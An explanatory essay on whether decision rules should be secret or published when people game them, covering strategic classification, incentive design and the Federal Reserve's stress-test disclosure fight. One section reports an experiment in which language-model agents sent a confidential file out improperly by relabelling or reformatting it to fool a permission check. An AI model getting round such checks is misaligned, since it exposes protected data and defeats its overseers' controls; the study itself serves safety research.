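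In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, approval is worth 1 to an applicant and refusal is worth −1. If f(u) is the result for someone who presents features u, and c(x, u) is the cost of moving there from her true features x, she presents whichever u maximises

f(u) − c(x, u).

She will therefore spend up to 2 to turn a refusal into an approval. The lender's error is the share of applicants it sorts wrongly after they have all made their changes.

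Suppose that applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that only those above 60 will repay. A loan is worth 2 to an applicant, and raising a score costs 0.2 per point, so no applicant will raise hers by more than 10 points. Raising a score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone above 50 gets a loan and 10% of its decisions are wrong. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, every decision is right, because only applicants above 60 will do what it takes to reach 70.

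The second lender's rule still works when borrowers know it completely, because the lender has already allowed for gaming. But good borrowers with scores between 60 and 70 have to pay to look better than they are.

### The price of opacity

For extra safety, a lender might raise the bar to 70 and hide it. Ghalme and colleagues call this lender optimistic. Its applicants have to guess the bar from what they hear, and they act on their guess.

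| Lender's bar | Bar that applicants expect | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 (published) | none |
| 70 | 68 | refuses 10% who would repay |
| 70 | 72 | refuses 2% who would repay |
| 60 | 60 (published) | approves 10% who will not repay |
| 60 | 58 | none |
| 60 | 62 | approves 8% who will not repay |

If applicants expect a bar of 68, those between 58 and 68 raise their scores to 68, and those between 68 and 70 think they already qualify. The true bar is 70, so the lender refuses them all, including every good borrower between 60 and 70. The *price of opacity* is the lender's error when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error when they respond to the published rule. Here it is 10 percentage points, although the guessed and true bars classify only 2% of applicants differently.

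Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose results change in this way the *enlargement set*, because a small disagreement between two rules can affect a much larger group. They prove that everyone in this set is refused under secrecy but would have been approved under transparency. They also show when secrecy must hurt the lender. Suppose the published rule gets 3% of decisions wrong and the enlargement set contains 10% of applicants. Secrecy reverses the decisions for that 10%, which corrects at most 3% of all decisions and makes at least 7% wrong. The price of opacity, meaning the rise in the error rate, is therefore at least 4 percentage points.

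A more accurate guess does not necessarily help. Applicants who expected a bar of 69.9 would do as badly as those who expected 68, since both would stop just short. The model probably exaggerates this danger, because its applicants treat their guess as certain. Applicants who knew they might be wrong would aim a little higher, as in the third row of the table, and the lender's error would shrink to 2%.

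The price of opacity was also quite large in Ghalme and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and a large set of real loan requests. A lender that knew what its applicants believed about its rule could adjust the rule to match. If they all aimed for 68, it could lower the bar to 68 and get only 2% of decisions wrong. But a lender that hides its rule usually can't observe those beliefs, so hiding the rule also makes applicants' behaviour harder to predict.

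In the last three rows, the lender does better with secrecy. A lender that has made no allowance for gaming gets 10% of its decisions wrong if it publishes the bar, and fewer if applicants have to guess where the bar is. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, and that a naive lender with a secret rule can outperform the best transparent one. So secrecy can substitute for a robust rule, but adding it to one can do harm.

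As applicants learn where each lender sets its bar, error returns to 10% for the naive lender, whose bar is 60, and falls to zero for the robust lender, whose bar is 70. Hardt and colleagues had warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", partly because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A designer who expects to use her rule for years therefore has good reason to choose the robust rule and publish it, even if the naive one would do better for the first few months.

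### Applicants who know last year's rule

A designer may also be learning, and change her rule whenever it makes a mistake. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models agents who arrive one at a time and see all the earlier rules but not the current one, much as university applicants may know past years' cut-off scores. The agents respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules. The latest has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ² and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1.

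The latest rule makes up about half of the average when γ is 0.5 and about a tenth when γ is 0.9. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it roughly measures how many past rules still matter to the agents.

Suppose a college has long admitted applicants who took a statistics course, and now secretly prefers a physics course. Applicants have time for only one. After n years, the new rule has a weight of 1 − γⁿ in the average, and applicants switch to physics once that weight exceeds one half. This takes two years if γ is 0.5 and seven if it is 0.9. Until then, the college turns away able applicants every year because they followed the old rule. If it had announced the change, they could have switched at once.

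The other symbol, k_in, is the largest number of different starting points that agents can make look the same. Suppose applicants with any of four school records can retake exams to get a fifth record, R. Counting R itself, five starting records can lead to R, so k_in is 5. If the college announces that R is not good enough, nobody has a reason to acquire it, so an applicant who presents R must have started with it. If the college doesn't say so, some applicants acquire R hoping it will be enough. When the college later learns that it refused a good applicant with R, it can't tell which of the five records she started with. In the worst case, it needs about five times as many mistakes to learn as much.

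Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) in some conditions and by k_in in others. Their algorithm limits the increase to roughly the product of these factors, about 50 times in the example with γ at 0.9 and k_in at 5. The factor k_in appears even when the rule is published if agents who have no chance of approval change their features anyway. Agents with slightly wrong beliefs can have the same effect, because some useless changes look worthwhile to them.

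These are worst-case results for a designer who uses no randomness and faces an unfavorable sequence of agents. The proofs also assume that some rule would sort everybody correctly, and a designer who used that rule from the start would make no mistakes whether she published it or not. The agents see every earlier rule in full, so the designer hides only her latest change. The result is therefore most relevant to a designer who hopes to stay ahead of agents by changing the rule. If she never changed it, the average of past rules would equal the current rule, and agents would already know it.

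### Unequal learning

A hidden rule is rarely equally hidden from everyone. Suppose an applicant to the lender with the secret bar of 70 knows the scores of friends who applied earlier and whether they got their loans. If the friends' scores are spread evenly and they did nothing to raise them, an applicant with four such friends can expect to narrow the bar to a range about 37 points wide. With 49 friends, the range is about four points. Since nobody can profitably raise a score by more than 10 points, the applicant with four friends is more or less guessing what score to aim for, while the one with 49 has a fairly good idea.

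Ghalme and colleagues found in their loan data that secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections. Information pooled by strangers can partly replace what these people would otherwise learn from friends. In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA asked the public to donate their credit records so that it could reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. But the people who know about such projects and have time to use them are probably not the ones who most need the help.

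Groups may also learn different parts of a rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Yahav Bechavod and colleagues, 2022) models people who infer a rule from peers who have already applied. Suppose a lender rewards both income and savings. If everybody in a neighbourhood has about the same savings, its residents can see from one another's results that income matters, but not that savings do. They may then spend a year trying to raise their income when a few months of saving would have helped more.

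This work is about effort that makes people better borrowers, so it bears on the claim that knowing a rule defeats its purpose. Someone who pays off a debt because the lender rewards it is doing what the lender wants. Bechavod and colleagues found that the rule that produces the most total improvement across groups can leave some groups' members worse than they started, because partial knowledge of the rule directs their effort to the wrong things. In many natural cases, though, a designer can find a rule under which every group improves as much as possible.

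Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend for features that people can fake and hardest for those they can change only through real improvement. Many features are a mixture of the two. A long credit history is some evidence of reliability, but an applicant can also get one by leaving an unused card in a drawer. A lender could publish the weight it gives to late payments, which are hard to avoid except by paying on time, and keep secret the weight it gives to the number of cards. If the published part accounts for most decisions, people with few friends to learn from lose less from the secret part.

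### Why economists sometimes recommend opacity

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer make a case for keeping people uncertain about how they will be paid. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, but the worker finds one easier and only she knows which. If the employer publishes a rate for each task, she can concentrate on whichever suits her.

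For example, suppose that in a week she could produce 12 units of the easy task or 10 of the hard one. If both tasks pay a published rate of 10 a unit, she does only the easy one and earns 120. Suppose instead the employer says that a coin toss after the work is done will decide which task pays 20 a unit and which pays nothing. If she still does only the easy task, she earns 240 or nothing, for an average of 120. If she splits the week evenly, she earns 120 or 100, for an average of 110. A worker who dislikes risk may well give up 10 on average to avoid a week without pay, and the employer then gets both tasks done.

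Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that opaque schemes like this lead to more balanced effort but expose the worker to more risk, so the employer has to compensate her for it. In some settings, the best opaque scheme beats every transparent one they consider. This is most likely when the two tasks are worth much more together than separately, the worker only slightly prefers one of them, and she considerably dislikes risk. A worker who did not mind risk would ignore the coin and do the easy task, as before.

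The worker can know everything about this scheme except how the coin will land, so she can't learn from experience which task to favour next week. This makes the scheme more like a random inspection than a hidden cut-off. But repetition may still weaken it, because the good and bad tosses largely cancel out over 100 weeks. Her average weekly pay from doing only the easy task is still 120, with a standard deviation of 12, while splitting her effort every week brings 110 with a standard deviation of 1. If she has savings to carry her through the bad weeks, she may decide that the extra 10 is worth the remaining risk and do only the easy task, which the employer was trying to prevent.

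Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams study bank regulators' secrecy in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). A regulator uses a model to decide whether a bank's investments are too risky. If the bank knows the model, it can choose investments that the model wrongly passes. If it doesn't know the model, it may avoid investments that are good for society for fear of failing the test.

Suppose a lending programme earns the bank 10 if it passes the stress test and costs it 30 if it fails. The bank will offer the programme only if it thinks the chance of passing is above 75%. If 60% of such programmes would pass under the secret model, the bank offers none of them, including the good ones. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank offers exactly the programmes that pass, even where the model is wrong. The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If 80% would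 then pass, the bank offers them all, and the other 20% still fail.

Leitner and Williams show that the easier secret test can solve the problem of excessive caution, but that some disclosure may still be best, such as when banks have a strong appetite for risk or a shortage of capital would not be very costly. Their argument for secrecy is good because it works even if the bank isn't foolish, but it requires the bank to remain unsure which investments will pass. A bank that has seen how several tests treated its small-business loans knows roughly which loans in the next batch will pass, instead of facing a 60% chance. The easier test then lets through more of the bad ones.

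### A hidden cap in a single round

An experiment from August 2026 is similar to the computing pool. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first paper of a research programme called POLIS, had four language-model agents share 100 units of computing power. Each agent saw what all four needed and made one request. The system cut any request above 30 units to 30, and if the total still exceeded 100, it shrank everyone's share in proportion. The agents knew the cap was 30 in only one of the two conditions.

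Among agents that needed less than 30 and pursued only their own interest, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, and seven were when it was shown. When the agents' goal was the welfare of the whole group, showing the cap raised the number from two to 16. Both increases were statistically significant, so secrecy did reduce the over-requesting that worries the pool's manager.

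But the effect was small, about 3 percentage points under self-interest and 5 under the welfare goal, and it may not have been gaming. An agent that wants the group to do well has no obvious reason to take more than it needs, yet these agents asked for 30 more often than the selfish ones. A more likely explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to drift towards a number in view. People anchor too, so a manager might still want to hide the number, but to prevent anchoring rather than gaming.

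She could also deal with it more cheaply. In a third condition, the agents saw the cap along with a short instruction to treat it as a ceiling and ask only for what the task needed. Requests for exactly 30 then fell to zero of 256 under both goals. A separate comparison looked at GPT-4.1 Mini with the welfare goal:

| Arrangement | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.83 |
| Cap shown | 0.90 |
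| Cap shown, with the instruction | 0.93 |
| Cap hidden | 0.96 |
| Price that rises with congestion | 0.97 |

The hidden cap did better than either visible one, but a price did at least as well. Abdullah X made these comparisons after the main analysis and for only one model, so the small differences may not mean much. The main experiments used four fairly cheap models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and stronger models might respond differently.

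The experiment lasted one round, so it tested the hidden cap before anyone could learn it. Agents would probably have worked it out by the second round, because the system trimmed large requests instead of refusing them. An agent that asked for 40 and received exactly 30 would have had a very good idea of the cap. A team learns far less from the pool's refusals, since asking for 75 and getting nothing still leaves 74 possible caps.

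Another part of the study gives a better example of agents exploiting what they know about enforcement. An agent held a confidential file that it could send to an outside organisation only with approval or after an authorised clean-up. Software checked every transfer, and the prompt told the agent what the software checked. In one version, the software checked the file's current permissions, which the agent could change by relabelling or reformatting the file. Agents sent the file out improperly in 22 of the 96 episodes designed to allow this workaround. In another version, the software checked the file's original restriction, which the agent could not change, and no agent sent the file out improperly in the 96 matching episodes.

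The second kind of software, which repaired the weak check in the first, stopped every forbidden action that agents attempted. They attempted one in 51 of 384 episodes across all the scenarios. The agents knew how the software worked, but this didn't help them because they could not alter what it checked. Agents successfully tricked the first kind 22 times, and DeepSeek V3.2 was responsible for 18 of those. The study did not test agents who didn't know what the software checked, so secrecy might have protected the weak check for a while.

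### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

The US Federal Reserve has faced this choice, with much more at stake, in its stress tests of large banks. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes these tests as examining how banks' balance sheets would fare if economic conditions worsened. Barr, a Fed governor, was at the Treasury in 2009 when the government first used them as an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks. Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose in it. The estimate helps determine the bank's *stress capital buffer*, the capital it must hold above the ordinary minimum.

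A larger buffer makes a bank safer but leaves it less to lend or pay out to shareholders, so banks have a strong interest in the test results. For years the Fed published the scenarios and the results but kept the details of its models secret. Suppose a bank could see that the Fed's model predicts losses of 3% on one type of loan and 4% on another, while the bank's own staff expect 6% and 4%. Moving $10 billion from the second type to the first would reduce the bank's losses in the test by $100 million but increase its expected losses in a real recession by $200 million. If the model is secret, the bank doesn't know which loans offer this opportunity.

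Publishing the Fed's model could also make banks more alike. If they all studied it, they might neglect their own methods of assessing risk, creating what Barr calls a "model monoculture", and crowd into the same favoured assets. A mistake in the model would then affect every bank at once, which could do much more damage than one bank's gaming. Secrecy offers some protection against this even if every bank is honest.

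### Predictable results

Stress test results became predictable despite the secrecy. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, first published in 2015, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the losses that the Fed projected in successive tests. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Results under different scenarios in the 2014 test were also highly correlated. Glasserman and Tangirala argued that the results had become more predictable as the process matured, and so arguably less informative.

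This is good evidence that a bank could forecast its next result without seeing the model, but weaker evidence that it could game the test. The correlation may be high partly because banks hold much the same assets from one year to the next and the Fed's hypothetical recessions resemble one another. A bank that knows how the test treats its present portfolio is like a team that has asked for 60 hours every day and knows only what happens at 60. To profit from the model's mistakes, the bank would have to know how the test treats portfolios it has never held.

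A bank can find that out only slowly, because it gets one result a year and rearranging billions of dollars of loans as an experiment is expensive. It can study other banks' results, but those banks differ from it in many ways at once. The Fed can also revise its models in the meantime. The premise that agents see enough outcomes is therefore fairly weak here, and the details of the models might have stayed useful secrets for a long time. Publishing them lets a bank test any portfolio without buying a loan, much as if the pool's teams had been given an exact copy of its software.

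### The proposal to publish, and Barr's objections

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make its stress tests more transparent. Groups representing the banks sued it the same month. American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* explains their complaint that the tests set binding capital requirements without the public notice and comment that federal law requires for a new rule.

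In October 2025, the Fed published its models for comment and proposed a yearly schedule for disclosure and comment. The Fed would propose each year's scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish the final scenarios by 15 February and full documentation of the models by 15 May, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The public could also comment on any material change to the models before it took effect, according to a staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025).

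To make time for all this, the plan moved the date of the balance sheet used in the test from 31 December to 30 September. This gives the Fed some protection, because a bank's portfolio for the test would already be fixed when the proposed scenarios came out two weeks later, so the bank could not rearrange its loans to suit them. It could still prepare for the models, which it would know, and for the sort of scenario that the Fed usually writes.

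Barr voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk. He also expected more "window dressing", meaning temporary changes that make a balance sheet look safer, and more hedges that reduce losses in the test but that a bank could not realistically maintain in a crisis. Tighter limits on how the Fed writes its scenarios would make all of this easier. He noted that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

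Several of Barr's other objections have little to do with secrecy. He expected banks to complain about every model that was too strict and stay silent about the lenient ones, so that each round of comments would push requirements down. He also objected that the proposed models were less cautious than the old ones. If the Fed had used the new models for credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025, the banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or about $115 billion of capital. In the proposal, the Fed expected changes to the model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates.

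A regulator could publish a strict model or soften a secret one, so this part of the argument doesn't show that disclosure is a mistake. Neither does his worry that a yearly public review would make the tests slow to change. As an example, he said the tests that regulators once applied to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "became formulaic" and missed growing risks. A designer who publishes a rule needs to be able to correct it quickly once agents find its weak points. The legal procedure the banks demanded gives them the rule and slows corrections, which is probably worse than either alone.

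Supporters of the change make a point similar to Leitner and Williams's about caution. The banks' trade groups argue that transparency makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more prudently, according to Bao Yilong (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said transparency would assure the public that the test properly reflects the risks banks take. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published model, much as honest researchers find flaws in open software. If a model underestimates the risk of some loans, keeping it secret doesn't correct the error, and banks may already hold those loans for other reasons.

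Banking Dive reports that Barr suggested another approach, in which the Fed could stop using the tests to set binding requirements, raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, and keep the tests as a flexible way to look for weaknesses. Banks would then gain much less from gaming the tests, so what they knew about them would matter less. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, made a similar proposal. But banks would have less reason to prepare for a test with no consequences, and they could study the ordinary requirements too, since those would be public rules.

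### Where the rule stands

The Fed began using the new process before it had adopted the rule. For the 2026 test, it posted proposed and final scenarios and a review of the comments (Federal Reserve, *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*). In February 2026, it also decided to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, describing the freeze as the stagnation he had warned about, since the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks.

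A milder hypothetical recession explains the June 2026 stress test results at least as well as gaming does. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. But Barr had already placed that year's proposed scenario at the mild end of the historical range, and the final scenario was much the same. The buffers were also frozen, so banks could not lower their requirements by doing well on the test.

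Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Barr cast the only vote against. The final rules are close to the proposal and remain in place in December 2026. Each year the public can comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) reports that, from the 2028 tests onwards, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

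Averaging does little to discourage window dressing. Suppose a bank uses a temporary hedge to lower its projected loss by one percentage point in a single year. Its buffer will be half a point lower for two years, instead of one point lower for one year as under the old system. The bank gains about as much in total, and it knows further ahead what the hedge will be worth.

Nobody can yet measure how much gaming the disclosure has caused, because the first buffers based on the revised models aren't due until 2027. Barr's prediction can be tested by checking whether banks gradually hold more of the loans on which the published models project smaller losses than the banks' own models do. If they do, making the models secret again won't be enough. The Fed would have to replace them with models different enough that knowing the old ones would be little help, and the new rules would require it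 to show banks the replacements first.
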